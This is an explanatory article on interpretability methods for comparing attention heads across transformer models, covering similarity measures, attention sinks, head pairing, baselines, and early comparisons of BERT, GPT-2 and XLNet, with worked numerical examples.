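# Comparing attention heads across transformer models by the attention they produce

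## What an attention head produces, and why heads of two models are hard to compare

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small components that carry information from one token's position to another's. For each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens of the text and draws more on those with larger weights. Because the weights apply to the text, which is outside the model, one can run two models on the same text and score how similar their heads are, even if the models differ in almost everything else.

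Such a score would have several uses. It could help researchers who have worked out what a head does in one model judge whether the finding carries over to another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams using the same design and data would even end up with the same heads. Engineers could save computation by working out attention weights once and reusing them wherever they would be nearly the same. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) explores this idea between the layers of a single model. Unusually similar heads might also be evidence that one developer has built on another's model without saying so.

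### One head, step by step

At every token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through it. A head reads from the residual stream at some positions and adds its result at others. Because the rest of a layer works on each position separately, information moves between positions only through heads.

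A head consists of four matrices (tables of numbers) learned in training: the query, key, value and output matrices. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes how they work together. Suppose a head is working at the position of "sat" in the text "The cat sat". It multiplies the residual stream at "sat" by the query matrix to get a query vector, and the residual stream at each of the three tokens by the key matrix to get three key vectors. Each token's score is the dot product of the query and that token's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The division keeps scores from growing so large that training stalls.

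Suppose the scores are 1 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "sat". The softmax function turns them into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each of these by their total, which gives 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. These three weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, are the head's attention vector at "sat". The head produces one such vector for each position, and these vectors are the rows of its attention matrix for this text.

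So far the head has moved nothing. It now multiplies the residual stream at each token by the value matrix, which gives a value vector for each token, and averages the value vectors with the attention weights. With made-up value vectors (0, 2) for "The", (1, 0) for "cat" and (4, 4) for "sat", the average is about (1.0, 0.8). The output matrix converts this short vector back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it there. In symbols, with *q* for the query at the current position, *k* and *v* for the keys and values, and *d* for the length of a key:

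a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q · k_l / √d)

output = W_O (Σ_j a_j v_j)

The word "sat" received less than a tenth of the weight but supplied more than a third of each number in the average, because its value vector was large.

Models that write text from left to right use causal masking, which prevents a position from drawing on later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce it by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The attention matrix then has only zeros above its diagonal. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is a one followed by zeros in every head of every such model. This shared row adds a little agreement to any comparison of whole matrices, but it doesn't show that the heads are similar.

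The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are completely separable. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. On a rhyming poem, one of the model's heads attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the vowel sounds match. It copies the line break, which makes a line break more likely as the next token. Simpler heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the same token and copy whatever followed it, do the copying in the same way and differ only in how they choose where to attend. An attention matrix records where a head attends but not what it copies, so any comparison of attention matrices could match two heads that copy quite different things.

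### Where much of the attention goes

Much of a model's attention goes to a token of no obvious interest. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt Meta's Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80 per cent of its attention on the marker that opens the text. A token that receives much of a head's attention regardless of the text is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token. Causal masking partly explains why. Every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token's representation takes in nothing from the others, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes it a natural anchor.

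Masking cannot fully explain this, because BERT, a Google model that reads in both directions and has no causal mask, shows something very similar. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages for *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, whereas an even spread would have given them about one sixty-fourth. They suggest that a head attends to separators when its particular function does not apply. In support of this, they computed how strongly small changes in each attention weight would affect the model's training loss, and found that the effect for separators was very small from layer 5 onwards.

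Barbero and colleagues found a possible mechanism in a head of Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. Of the value vectors they plotted, the opening marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it puts its weight on the marker. Sinks may not always contribute so little, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis according to which the sink holds structured information about the whole input and shapes what the model produces.

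Either way, sinks make it harder to compare models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78 per cent in the 405B model give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. If each head in one model is paired with each head in the other, roughly a third of the pairs therefore consist of two such heads. These pairs agree on most of their attention weight for reasons unrelated to the content of the text.

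### Why not compare the weights directly?

When two models differ in size, their matrices and the numbers in their residual streams can't be compared directly, though that would be simpler than using test texts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the residual stream a width of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large, so the entries cannot be lined up.

Even when two models have the same sizes, their weights are hard to compare, because different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists changes to a transformer's weights that leave its behaviour the same. One can reorder the heads within a layer, and a layer of 12 heads has 479,001,600 possible orders. Doubling every entry of a head's query matrix and halving every entry of its key matrix leaves the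 attention scores unchanged. Many more elaborate changes cancel in the same way, both between queries and keys and between values and outputs, though some ways of encoding word order narrow the choice. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, provided that every matrix reading from it or writing to it rotates to match, so the third entry of one model's residual stream can't be meaningfully compared with the third entry of another's.

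Training seems to use this freedom. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features and rebuilds it from them, on one copy and applied it to another. It rebuilt the second copy's activity less accurately than always guessing the average would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, it worked nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on. The rotations between copies looked like random draws. This result comes from one author's preprint on very small models and may not hold at larger scale. The method also needs two residual streams of equal width, which models of different sizes generally lack.

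Attention weights avoid most of these problems. Rotating the residual stream, or scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor, leaves every attention score unchanged, so the attention vectors don't change either. In any model that has "cat" as a token, the entry for "cat" is the weight on that token. Bali and colleagues chose attention matrices because these matrices relate tokens to tokens, a basis that separately trained models share.

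The remaining question is which heads to compare. BERT-base has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and BERT-large has 384 (24 layers of 16). Nothing in either model indicates which head in one, if any, corresponds to a given head in the other. Comparing every head pair, meaning one head from each model, produces a 144 by 384 table of 55,296 similarities. For the Llama models above, with 1,024 and 16,128 heads, the table has about 16.5 million.

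### Five choices

Every method for filling in and interpreting such a table must specify the test inputs, a common token axis, a comparison function, a pairing of heads or layers, and a baseline.

The test inputs matter because a head can do different things on different texts. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three apparently unrelated behaviours. It links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. On a test set full of dates, it would seem to handle only years. Formatting matters too. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with an opening marker always in the first position, then measured the share of heads with a sink at the first token, using a cut-off of 0.3. When they left the marker out at test time, the share fell from 91 per cent to almost nothing, and the models'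 predictions became far worse. So if only one of two models gets its usual marker, a comparison between them may mostly measure the effect of the missing marker.

Two models share a token axis only if they split text in the same way. If they don't, the usual remedy is to merge tokens into words. Clark and colleagues add up the attention *to* the pieces of a word and average the attention *from* them, which keeps each word's weights summing to one. If a head gives 0.2 to "inter" and 0.3 to "pret", the merged word receives 0.5. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule across models of different families. After merging, a head that links the pieces of a long word, as the one in Claude Haiku does, would appear to attend to the current word, and its links inside years would be lost in the same way.

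The comparison function turns two attention vectors, or two matrices, into one number. Bali and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers are in similar proportion. Others use measures designed for probabilities. Different measures can rank the same head pairs differently.

Comparing individual heads across models requires a way to pair them, because they have no given correspondence. A head's index is a poor guide even inside one model. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* used a distance that is zero for identical attention and found that it stayed around 0.05 between most whole layers but rose to about 0.2 between heads with the same index. Bali and colleagues instead compare each head with every head of the same layer in a refit (the same design trained again on the same data from a different random seed) and keep the highest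 value, the head's best-match score. This needs no prior correspondence, but several heads may have the same best match. Adding candidates can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so a head with 384 candidates is more likely to get a high score by chance than a head with 16. Another option is to compute a set-level similarity for two whole layers, which avoids pairing individual heads.

If the models differ in depth, their layers are usually matched by relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 12 of 24. Wu and colleagues found some support for this in BERT-base and BERT-large, whose hidden representations were more alike at equal relative depth. Comparing only heads at equal relative depth reduces the number of head pairs for these two models from 55,296 to 2,304, but it may miss a good match a layer or two away.

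A similarity of, say, 0.7 means little without a baseline, the similarity one would expect from two heads that share nothing of interest. Sinks and causal masking alone can push this baseline well above zero. One way to estimate it is to give the two models different, shuffled documents, so that any remaining agreement cannot come from the text. Another is to include untrained models. Wu and colleagues did this for hidden representations and found that, even with random weights, models of the same family resembled each other more than models of different families did. Some of the similarity between two related models may therefore come from their design rather than their training.

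## A worked example: scoring the heads of two small models by hand

The usual similarity scores are simple enough to compute by hand, which makes it easier to see where a high value can come from. Suppose two small models, A and B, read the same four-token text, and we compare one head from each. At the last position, the head from A has the attention vector p = (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and the head from B has q = (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0). Both heads put 0.9 of their weight on the first token, but the head from A puts the remaining 0.1 on the second token, while the head from B puts it on the third.

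### Four scores for two attention vectors

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the vectors by the product of their lengths:

cosine(p, q) = Σ_j p_j q_j / (√(Σ_j p_j²) · √(Σ_j q_j²))

The dot product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and each vector has length √0.82, so the cosine is 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine ranges from 0 (the heads attend to no token in common) to 1 (identical attention).

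Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average, written p̄ and q̄:

Pearson(p, q) = cosine(p − p̄, q − q̄)

Pearson correlation first subtracts the average weight, which is 0.25 for four weights that sum to one. This turns p into (0.65, −0.15, −0.25, −0.25) and q into (0.65, −0.25, −0.15, −0.25), and their correlation is 0.56 / 0.57 = 0.982. Pearson correlation can be negative, and it is undefined for a head that attends evenly, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros.

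Total variation is the amount of weight one would have to move to turn one vector into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

Here it is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is a distance, so 0 means identical attention and 1 means no overlap.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each vector with the average of the two, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_j p_j log₂(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j q_j log₂(q_j / m_j)

Terms with zero weight count as zero. If we toss a coin to choose a head, then draw a token according to that head's weights, the divergence is how much the token reveals, on average, about which head it came from. With p and q, nine draws in ten give the first token, which reveals nothing about the head, and the other one in ten identifies the head with certainty, so the divergence is 0.1 bit out of a possible 1.

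All four scores make these heads look very similar, but the measures need not agree. Take another pair, r = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and s = (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3), which spread their attention more widely:

| Measure | p and q | r and s |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.982 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.1 bit | 0.015 bit |

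The two pairs are equally far apart by total variation. p and q are the closer pair by cosine and Pearson, but r and s are closer by Jensen–Shannon. Cosine squares the weights when it computes lengths, so one large shared weight dominates the result. Pearson subtracts each vector's mean, which removes nearly everything r and s share, because their weights are fairly even.

Published comparisons use all of these. Bali and colleagues use the cosine, and Wu and colleagues try Pearson correlation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the plain distance between two matrices. *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) averages the total variation over all positions and subtracts it from one, which would give p and q a similarity of 0.9. A cosine of 0.9 in one paper therefore doesn't describe the same degree of resemblance as a total-variation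 similarity of 0.9 in another.

### Taking out the first token

If we drop the first token from p and q and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, the vectors become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These don't overlap, so the earlier resemblance came entirely from the attention sink. Their cosine is 0, their Pearson correlation is −0.5, and their total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are both at the maximum of 1.

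The effect is strong even when the sink takes less than nine tenths of the weight. If two heads each give the first token a weight of *s*, and each gives the rest to a single token that the other ignores, their cosine is s² / (s² + (1 − s)²). That is 0.5 when *s* is 0.5, but 0.94 when *s* is 0.8. Any two attention vectors with at least 0.8 on the first token have a cosine of at least 0.94, wherever the rest of their weight goes. Total variation is less sensitive, giving the two heads a similarity of 0.8 when *s* is 0.8. Nearly all heads are affected to some degree. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

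There is a reason to rescale the remaining weights instead of just deleting the first one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) splits a head's attention into two factors. If a_0 is the weight on the first token, the weight on any other token *j* is

a_j = (1 − a_0) · ã_j

where the rescaled weights ã_j sum to one. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is roughly the average of the other value vectors under ã, multiplied by 1 − a_0. The factor 1 − a_0 works like a volume control, and ã determines what the head passes on when the volume is up.

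Rescaling introduces two problems. If a head puts 0.999 of its attention on the first token, rescaling magnifies the remaining 0.001 until it counts as much as the attention of a fully active head. Also, once the first token is removed, causal masking lets the second position attend only to itself, so all heads agree there, as they already did at the first position. A careful comparison would leave out both positions.

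The sink weight also matters, because it affects how active a head is at each position. Two heads that are active and inactive at the same positions have a similarity that the rescaled vectors no longer show. It seems best to report two numbers, the similarity of the rescaled attention and the similarity of the sink weights. For the sink weights, we can use the sink score from *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which is the average weight that the first token receives from all positions.

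### From one position to a whole text

A text of *n* tokens gives each head an attention matrix with *n* rows. Wu and colleagues compare two heads row by row, using Pearson correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results. Bali and colleagues join each matrix's rows into one long vector and take the cosine between the two vectors.

Either way, the length of the text matters. Consider a head that always attends to the first token and another that always attends to the previous token (and to itself at position 1, where there is no previous token). These heads follow different rules, yet causal masking forces them to agree at position 1, and they agree at position 2 because the previous token there is the first token. They disagree everywhere else. Each flattened matrix contains *n* ones, two of which coincide, so

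cosine = 2 / (√n · √n) = 2 / n

This is 0.4 for a text of 5 tokens and 0.04 for one of 50. Averaging row by row gives the same values. Short prompts therefore make different heads look more alike, which may explain part of the drop in similarity that Bali and colleagues measured between refits as prompts got longer. Scores from texts of different lengths are hard to compare, so a baseline is useful only if its texts are as long as those being tested.

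When heads differ in how widely they attend, flattening also gives more weight to rows with concentrated attention. A row with all its weight on one token adds 1 to the squared length of the flattened vector, fifty times as much as a row spread evenly over 50 tokens, which adds 0.02. The earliest rows always have concentrated attention because they have few tokens to attend to.

### When the models split words differently

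Suppose the text is "They interpret dreams". Model A splits "interpret" into "inter" and "pret", and model B keeps it whole. A head of A has this attention matrix:

| From | They | inter | pret | dreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| pret | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| dreams | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under the merging rule of Clark and colleagues, one first sums the two middle columns. This turns the row for "inter" into (0.6, 0.4, 0), the row for "pret" into (0.2, 0.8, 0) and the row for "dreams" into (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Averaging the rows for "inter" and "pret" then gives a single row for "interpret":

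| From | They | interpret | dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| interpret | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| dreams | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Averaging the columns as well would have left the row for "dreams" with a total of 0.75 instead of 1.

Merging can make two heads look more similar than they are. If a head of B has the same row at "interpret" as the head of A, (0.4, 0.6, 0), the rows match perfectly, even though much of the 0.6 in A came from attention between the two halves of the word, which is a single token in B. Merging can also hide a similarity. Suppose both models have a head that always attends to the previous token. In B, the row for "interpret" is (1, 0, 0). In A, "inter" attends to "They" and "pret" attends to "inter", which merge into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The cosine of these rows is 0.71, though the heads follow the same rule. One could check for both effects by separately scoring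 the words that both models leave whole.

### Pairing the heads

Averaged over the test texts, each head pair now has one similarity. Suppose model A has two heads and model B has three, with these similarities:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best-match score of a1 is 0.9 and that of a2 is 0.85, both with b1, so the mean from A to B is 0.875. From B to A, the best-match scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.6. The same table therefore supports both "nearly every head of A has a counterpart in B" and "B is only moderately similar to A". The means differ because b3 resembles no head of A, which lowers the mean from B to A but doesn't affect the mean from A to B.

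One-to-one matching allows each head only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total score. Pairing a1 with b1 would leave a2 with b2 or b3, for a mean of 0.55 at best. Pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 gives (0.8 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.825. Trying every pairing is impractical with many heads, but the Hungarian algorithm and related methods find the best one quickly. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) uses such an algorithm, with a running time that grows with the cube of the number of units.

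One-to-one matching prevents several heads from being matched to the same partner, but it still leaves b3 out of the score. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) illustrate a possible consequence with neurons instead of heads. They construct two three-neuron networks with nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains a counterpart for every neuron in both. The small networks have a similarity of 0 to each other, but each has a best-match score of 1 with the large one. More generally, they point out that a wide network tends to look similar to everything under both best-match and one-to-one scoring.

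Their remedy, soft matching, lets a unit split its match among several partners but requires every unit on both sides to take part equally. In the example, a1 and a2 each have half a unit of matching to give out, and b1, b2 and b3 each receive a third. The best plan gives all of b2 to a1 and all of b3 to a2, and shares b1 equally between them:

0.8 · ⅓ + 0.1 · ⅓ + 0.9 · ⅙ + 0.85 · ⅙ = 0.592

The value is the same in both directions, and b3 now lowers it. Whether b3 should lower it depends on the question. To find out whether a particular head in a small model has a counterpart in a large one, we need the best-match score, since the large model's extra heads don't matter there. Soft matching seems fairer for comparing whole models.

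The score also depends on whether we average over texts before or after choosing the best candidate. Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 on two texts, and a second has 0.3 and 0.9. Averaging first gives 0.6. Choosing the best candidate for each text and then averaging gives 0.9, although neither candidate matches well on both texts. Bhojanapalli et al. and Bali et al. both average first, so each head is matched to the same candidate on every text.

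### More candidates, higher scores

How much a larger pool of candidates raises a best-match score is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the similarities are pure noise, *k* independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. All of them fall below a value *x* with probability x^k, so the expected maximum is

∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = k / (k + 1)

This is 0.923 for the 12 heads of one BERT-base layer and 0.997 for all 384 heads of BERT-large.

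Real similarities bunch around a typical value, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If they followed a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the expected maximum would be about 0.66 for 12 candidates and about 0.8 for 384. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, under mild conditions, the rise is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Candidates that resemble one another, such as heads in neighbouring layers, reduce the rise further because they provide fewer independent chances of a high score.

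When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in the other model instead of only those in the same layer, scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. Pool size probably explains most of the rise, but a head's true counterpart may also be in the next layer, and the rise alone doesn't show how much each factor contributes. When a small model is compared with a large one, each head has more candidates in the small-to-large search than in the large-to-small search, so part of any difference between the two scores comes from pool size.

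### Scoring whole layers at once

One set-level similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare layers of neurons, and Wu and colleagues apply it to attention. For a layer of heads, write a table X with one column for each head and one row for each pair of words in each text, so that an entry is the weight that one head puts on one word from another. Make a table Y for the other model's layer, with the same rows. Subtract from each column its average. The linear version of CKA is then

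CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If one layer has 12 heads and the other 16, YᵀX is a table of 16 by 12 numbers, each measuring how one head of one layer varies together with one head of the other. CKA adds up the squares of all 192 and divides by a term that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two layers need the same rows but not the same number of columns, which is why CKA can compare layers with different numbers of heads.

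With a single head on each side, CKA is the square of the Pearson correlation. For p and q it is 0.965, so subtracting the average does not remove the sink.

Rotating the columns of a table replaces the heads with certain blends of them but does not change the CKA. For example, suppose that at one position the two heads of one layer attend (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), and those of the other layer attend (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 0, 0.25). After centring, the second table is a rotated and shrunken copy of the first, so the CKA is exactly 1. But no head has an exact counterpart in the other layer. Three of the four head pairs have a Pearson correlation of 0.71, and the fourth has −0.71.

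Kornblith and colleagues want comparisons of neurons to ignore rotations. They argue that gradient descent from a random start with no preferred direction is equally likely to learn a layer or a rotated version of it, and the weights that read from the layer can undo the rotation. This argument doesn't apply well to heads. A transformer can reorder its heads freely, but it generally can't replace two heads with two blends of them, because each head has its own softmax and its own narrow value and output matrices. A rotation therefore generally produces a layer of heads that the model could not have learned. Ignoring rotations may discard too much even for neurons, since Khosla and Williams report that individual units' responses match across networks more closely than expected by chance, in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks.

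CKA is also insensitive to small components. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the components of a BERT layer's activity one at a time, starting with the smallest, and measured the CKA distance between the damaged layer and the original. In the last layer, this distance exceeded the distance between two BERTs trained from different seeds only after 97 per cent of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer's activity had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent on a task where guessing gives 50. In a layer of attention heads, the largest component may well be the shared sink, in which case CKA would mostly measure the sink.

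CKA's upward bias is a smaller problem for heads than for neurons. Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA of two unrelated layers is above zero and grows roughly with the number of columns divided by the number of rows. This ratio is 0.77 for 768 neurons and 1,000 texts, and about 0.001 for 12 heads and 10,000 word pairs. Word pairs from one text are far from independent, though, so the effective number of rows is smaller. The bias can be serious in practice. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared brain scans with image networks. In brain regions that showed no real alignment with the network, ordinary CKA was as high for shuffled data as for data in the right order.

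### A baseline for each artefact

The natural baseline for agreement that comes from sinks, masking or text length is to run the two models on different documents with the same number of tokens. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, use this baseline for a score of how much attention each token receives from a whole model. The average correlation between one model and the consensus of the others is 0.87 on the same document and 0.02 on a different one. The second figure is this low partly because they first divide the text into 50 stretches and subtract the average of each to remove the effects of position. Their models split text into tokens differently, so they copy each token's score to every character in it and compare characters. That works for one number per token but would be unwieldy for whole attention matrices.

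The baseline depends on what one shuffles. If one reassigns whole texts, p and q keep their shared sink, and the baseline is about as high as the score. If one shuffles the individual weights within q, the two large weights line up only a quarter of the time and the average cosine falls to 0.305, which makes 0.988 look impressive. But the weights of one attention matrix are a dependent group, and Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail when samples come in such groups, unless the shuffling keeps the groups intact.

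Gröger and colleagues also provide a way of turning a baseline into a corrected score. One computes the similarity for the correct pairing of inputs and for, say, 200 random pairings, sorts all 201 values, and takes the one at the 95 per cent mark as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.8 if the threshold is 0.5, but only 0.33 if it is 0.85. A best-match score requires repeating the whole procedure for each random pairing, which means applying the same reassignment of texts to every head of one model, recomputing the full table, and taking the maximum again. Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial networks made of random numbers. The highest uncorrected CKA over all layer pairs was larger for networks of 128 layers than for networks of 2. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this difference, but calibrating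 each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not.

The correction can change conclusions. In 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. Calibrating attention scores could matter as much, since best-match comparisons between heads rely on the same kind of search.

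Shuffling documents isolates agreement that depends on the text, so it gives no credit to heads that agree only because of position. For example, two heads that always attend to the previous token agree on any pair of documents, so their calibrated score is zero, although they share a real and possibly useful behaviour. Crediting such heads requires a comparison in which position gives no advantage, such as the average similarity between a previous-token head and all the other heads in the opposite model.

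Measuring the agreement that comes from the models' design requires a baseline of untrained models instead. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) builds such a baseline for image networks from every pair among 50 random networks, and tests whether trained pairs stand out from it. For attention, an untrained model can give a misleadingly high baseline. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the scores of two random heads differ as much as unrelated numbers would, but their proof concerns scores before the softmax. If those scores are small, as they may be before training, the softmax makes both heads spread their attention almost evenly. For example, scores of (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) point in opposite directions, but the resulting attention vectors have a cosine of 0.99.

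Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained a six-layer BERT on random data. This at least partly avoids the problem, because training has moved the weights. The best-matching heads in different layers of this model were less similar to each other than those of a BERT trained on Wikipedia, whether the test texts were random or natural. In that case at least, the similarity came from learning natural language rather than from the architecture.

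Refits also show how high a score gets when two models are as alike as training allows. Ding and colleagues use the distance between seeds in this way, and Maiorca and colleagues compare their scores with those from ten copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differ only in their seed. If two refits reach only 0.7 on some measure, then 0.65 between models from different developers is a striking result, unless unrelated heads already reach 0.6.

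## The first comparisons: heads within BERT, then layers across six pre-trained models

Researchers first compared heads within a single model, where every head reads the same tokens. In 2019 they usually chose BERT-base, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. For each pair, Clark and colleagues summed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two heads' attention vectors over all the tokens in their data. They then plotted the heads in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match the summed divergences as closely as possible.

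Heads with similar behaviour formed clusters, and heads in the same layer tended to lie close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues, because earlier research had found that translation models can improve when training encourages their heads to behave differently. They suggest that dropout may be responsible. Dropout sets random attention weights to zero during training, which presumably makes it useful to have several heads doing the same job.

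Attention sinks, the tokens that collect BERT's spare attention, could also explain the closeness because they change with depth. Early heads attend to the marker that opens the text, middle heads to the separators, and deep heads to full stops and commas. If two middle heads both put half of their weight on the separators, split in the same way, their divergence is at most 0.5 bit, even if the rest of their attention does not overlap. An early head and a middle head with different sinks can have a divergence of 1 bit, the maximum. Heads in one layer could therefore be close together even if they have different functions. In layer 8, for example, one head attends from determiners such as "the" to their noun with 94 per cent accuracy, and another from direct objects to their verb with 87 per cent. The direct-object head attends mostly to separators when the attending token is not a noun.

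Many of BERT's heads also follow a few simple templates. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention matrices into five types, labelling about 400 by hand and training a classifier to label the rest. Four of the types were attention to special tokens, attention to neighbouring tokens, a mixture of these two, and attention within one sentence of a pair. The fifth, for everything else, accounted for 32 to 61 per cent of the matrices, depending on the task. A head that follows one of the templates will have near-copies elsewhere in the model, so its best-match score should be high.

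### Do layers repeat each other's attention?

In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared attention heads in two BERT models, of 12 and 24 layers, and in a 12-layer image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens. They averaged their total-variation similarity over 10,000 examples and plotted the score of the most similar head pair for every pair of layers. Neighbouring layers scored highest. But the 24-layer BERT has 16 heads per layer, so each plotted value is the highest of 256 head pairs, and a high value shows only that the two layers have at least one pair of similar heads.

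They also ranked the 16 heads of each layer by their best match in the layer before. The top head reached a similarity of about 0.8, the fifth from the bottom about 0.6, and the lowest under 0.5. They conclude that most heads compute attention similar to that of the previous layer. However, 0.6 is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. If this model's heads attend to separators as BERT-base's do, two middle-layer heads can both put half of their attention on separators, which alone gives them a similarity of 0.5.

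Bhojanapalli and colleagues then trained models in which some layers copy attention weights from an earlier layer instead of computing their own. The copying layers still learn their own value and output matrices. In MNLI, one of the test tasks, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The ordinary 24-layer BERT scored 87.97 per cent, and a version in which 12 layers copied their attention weights scored 87.75.

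This is limited evidence that the repeated attention was redundant, because the experiment barely distinguishes copied attention from none. A version trained with no attention in 12 of its layers scored 87.3 per cent, and scores varied by about 0.3 points between runs of the same design. The experiment also provides little information about swapping similar heads in a finished model, because these models could adapt to the copying throughout training.

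### Six models and two kinds of score

In 2020, Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to separately trained models. They ran six models on the development set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. The models came from three families, each with a 12-layer and a 24-layer version, for a total of 108 layers. BERT-base and BERT-large learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 small and medium learned to predict the next token from the preceding text. XLNet-base and XLNet-large learned to predict words in many different orders.

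Wu and colleagues scored pairs of layers with two kinds of measure. One kind, the best-match measures, compares each head in one layer with its closest match in the other, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, Pearson correlation or matrix distance, and averages the resulting scores. Because these scores depend on how well single heads match, Wu and colleagues regard them as a test of whether individual heads hold the same information.

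The set-level measures include CKA and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first reduces each layer's table of attention weights to the components that account for 99 per cent of its variation. It then looks for a combination of heads in one layer and a combination in the other whose weights are as strongly correlated as possible. It repeats this for further, uncorrelated combinations and averages the correlations. A third measure works in the same way but gives more weight to the combinations that matter most in one of the layers.

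Heatmaps show the results, with one coloured cell for each pair of layers. Layers from the same model or family were the most alike under both Jensen–Shannon and CKA. In GPT-2, nearly all layers resembled each other, except those at the bottom.

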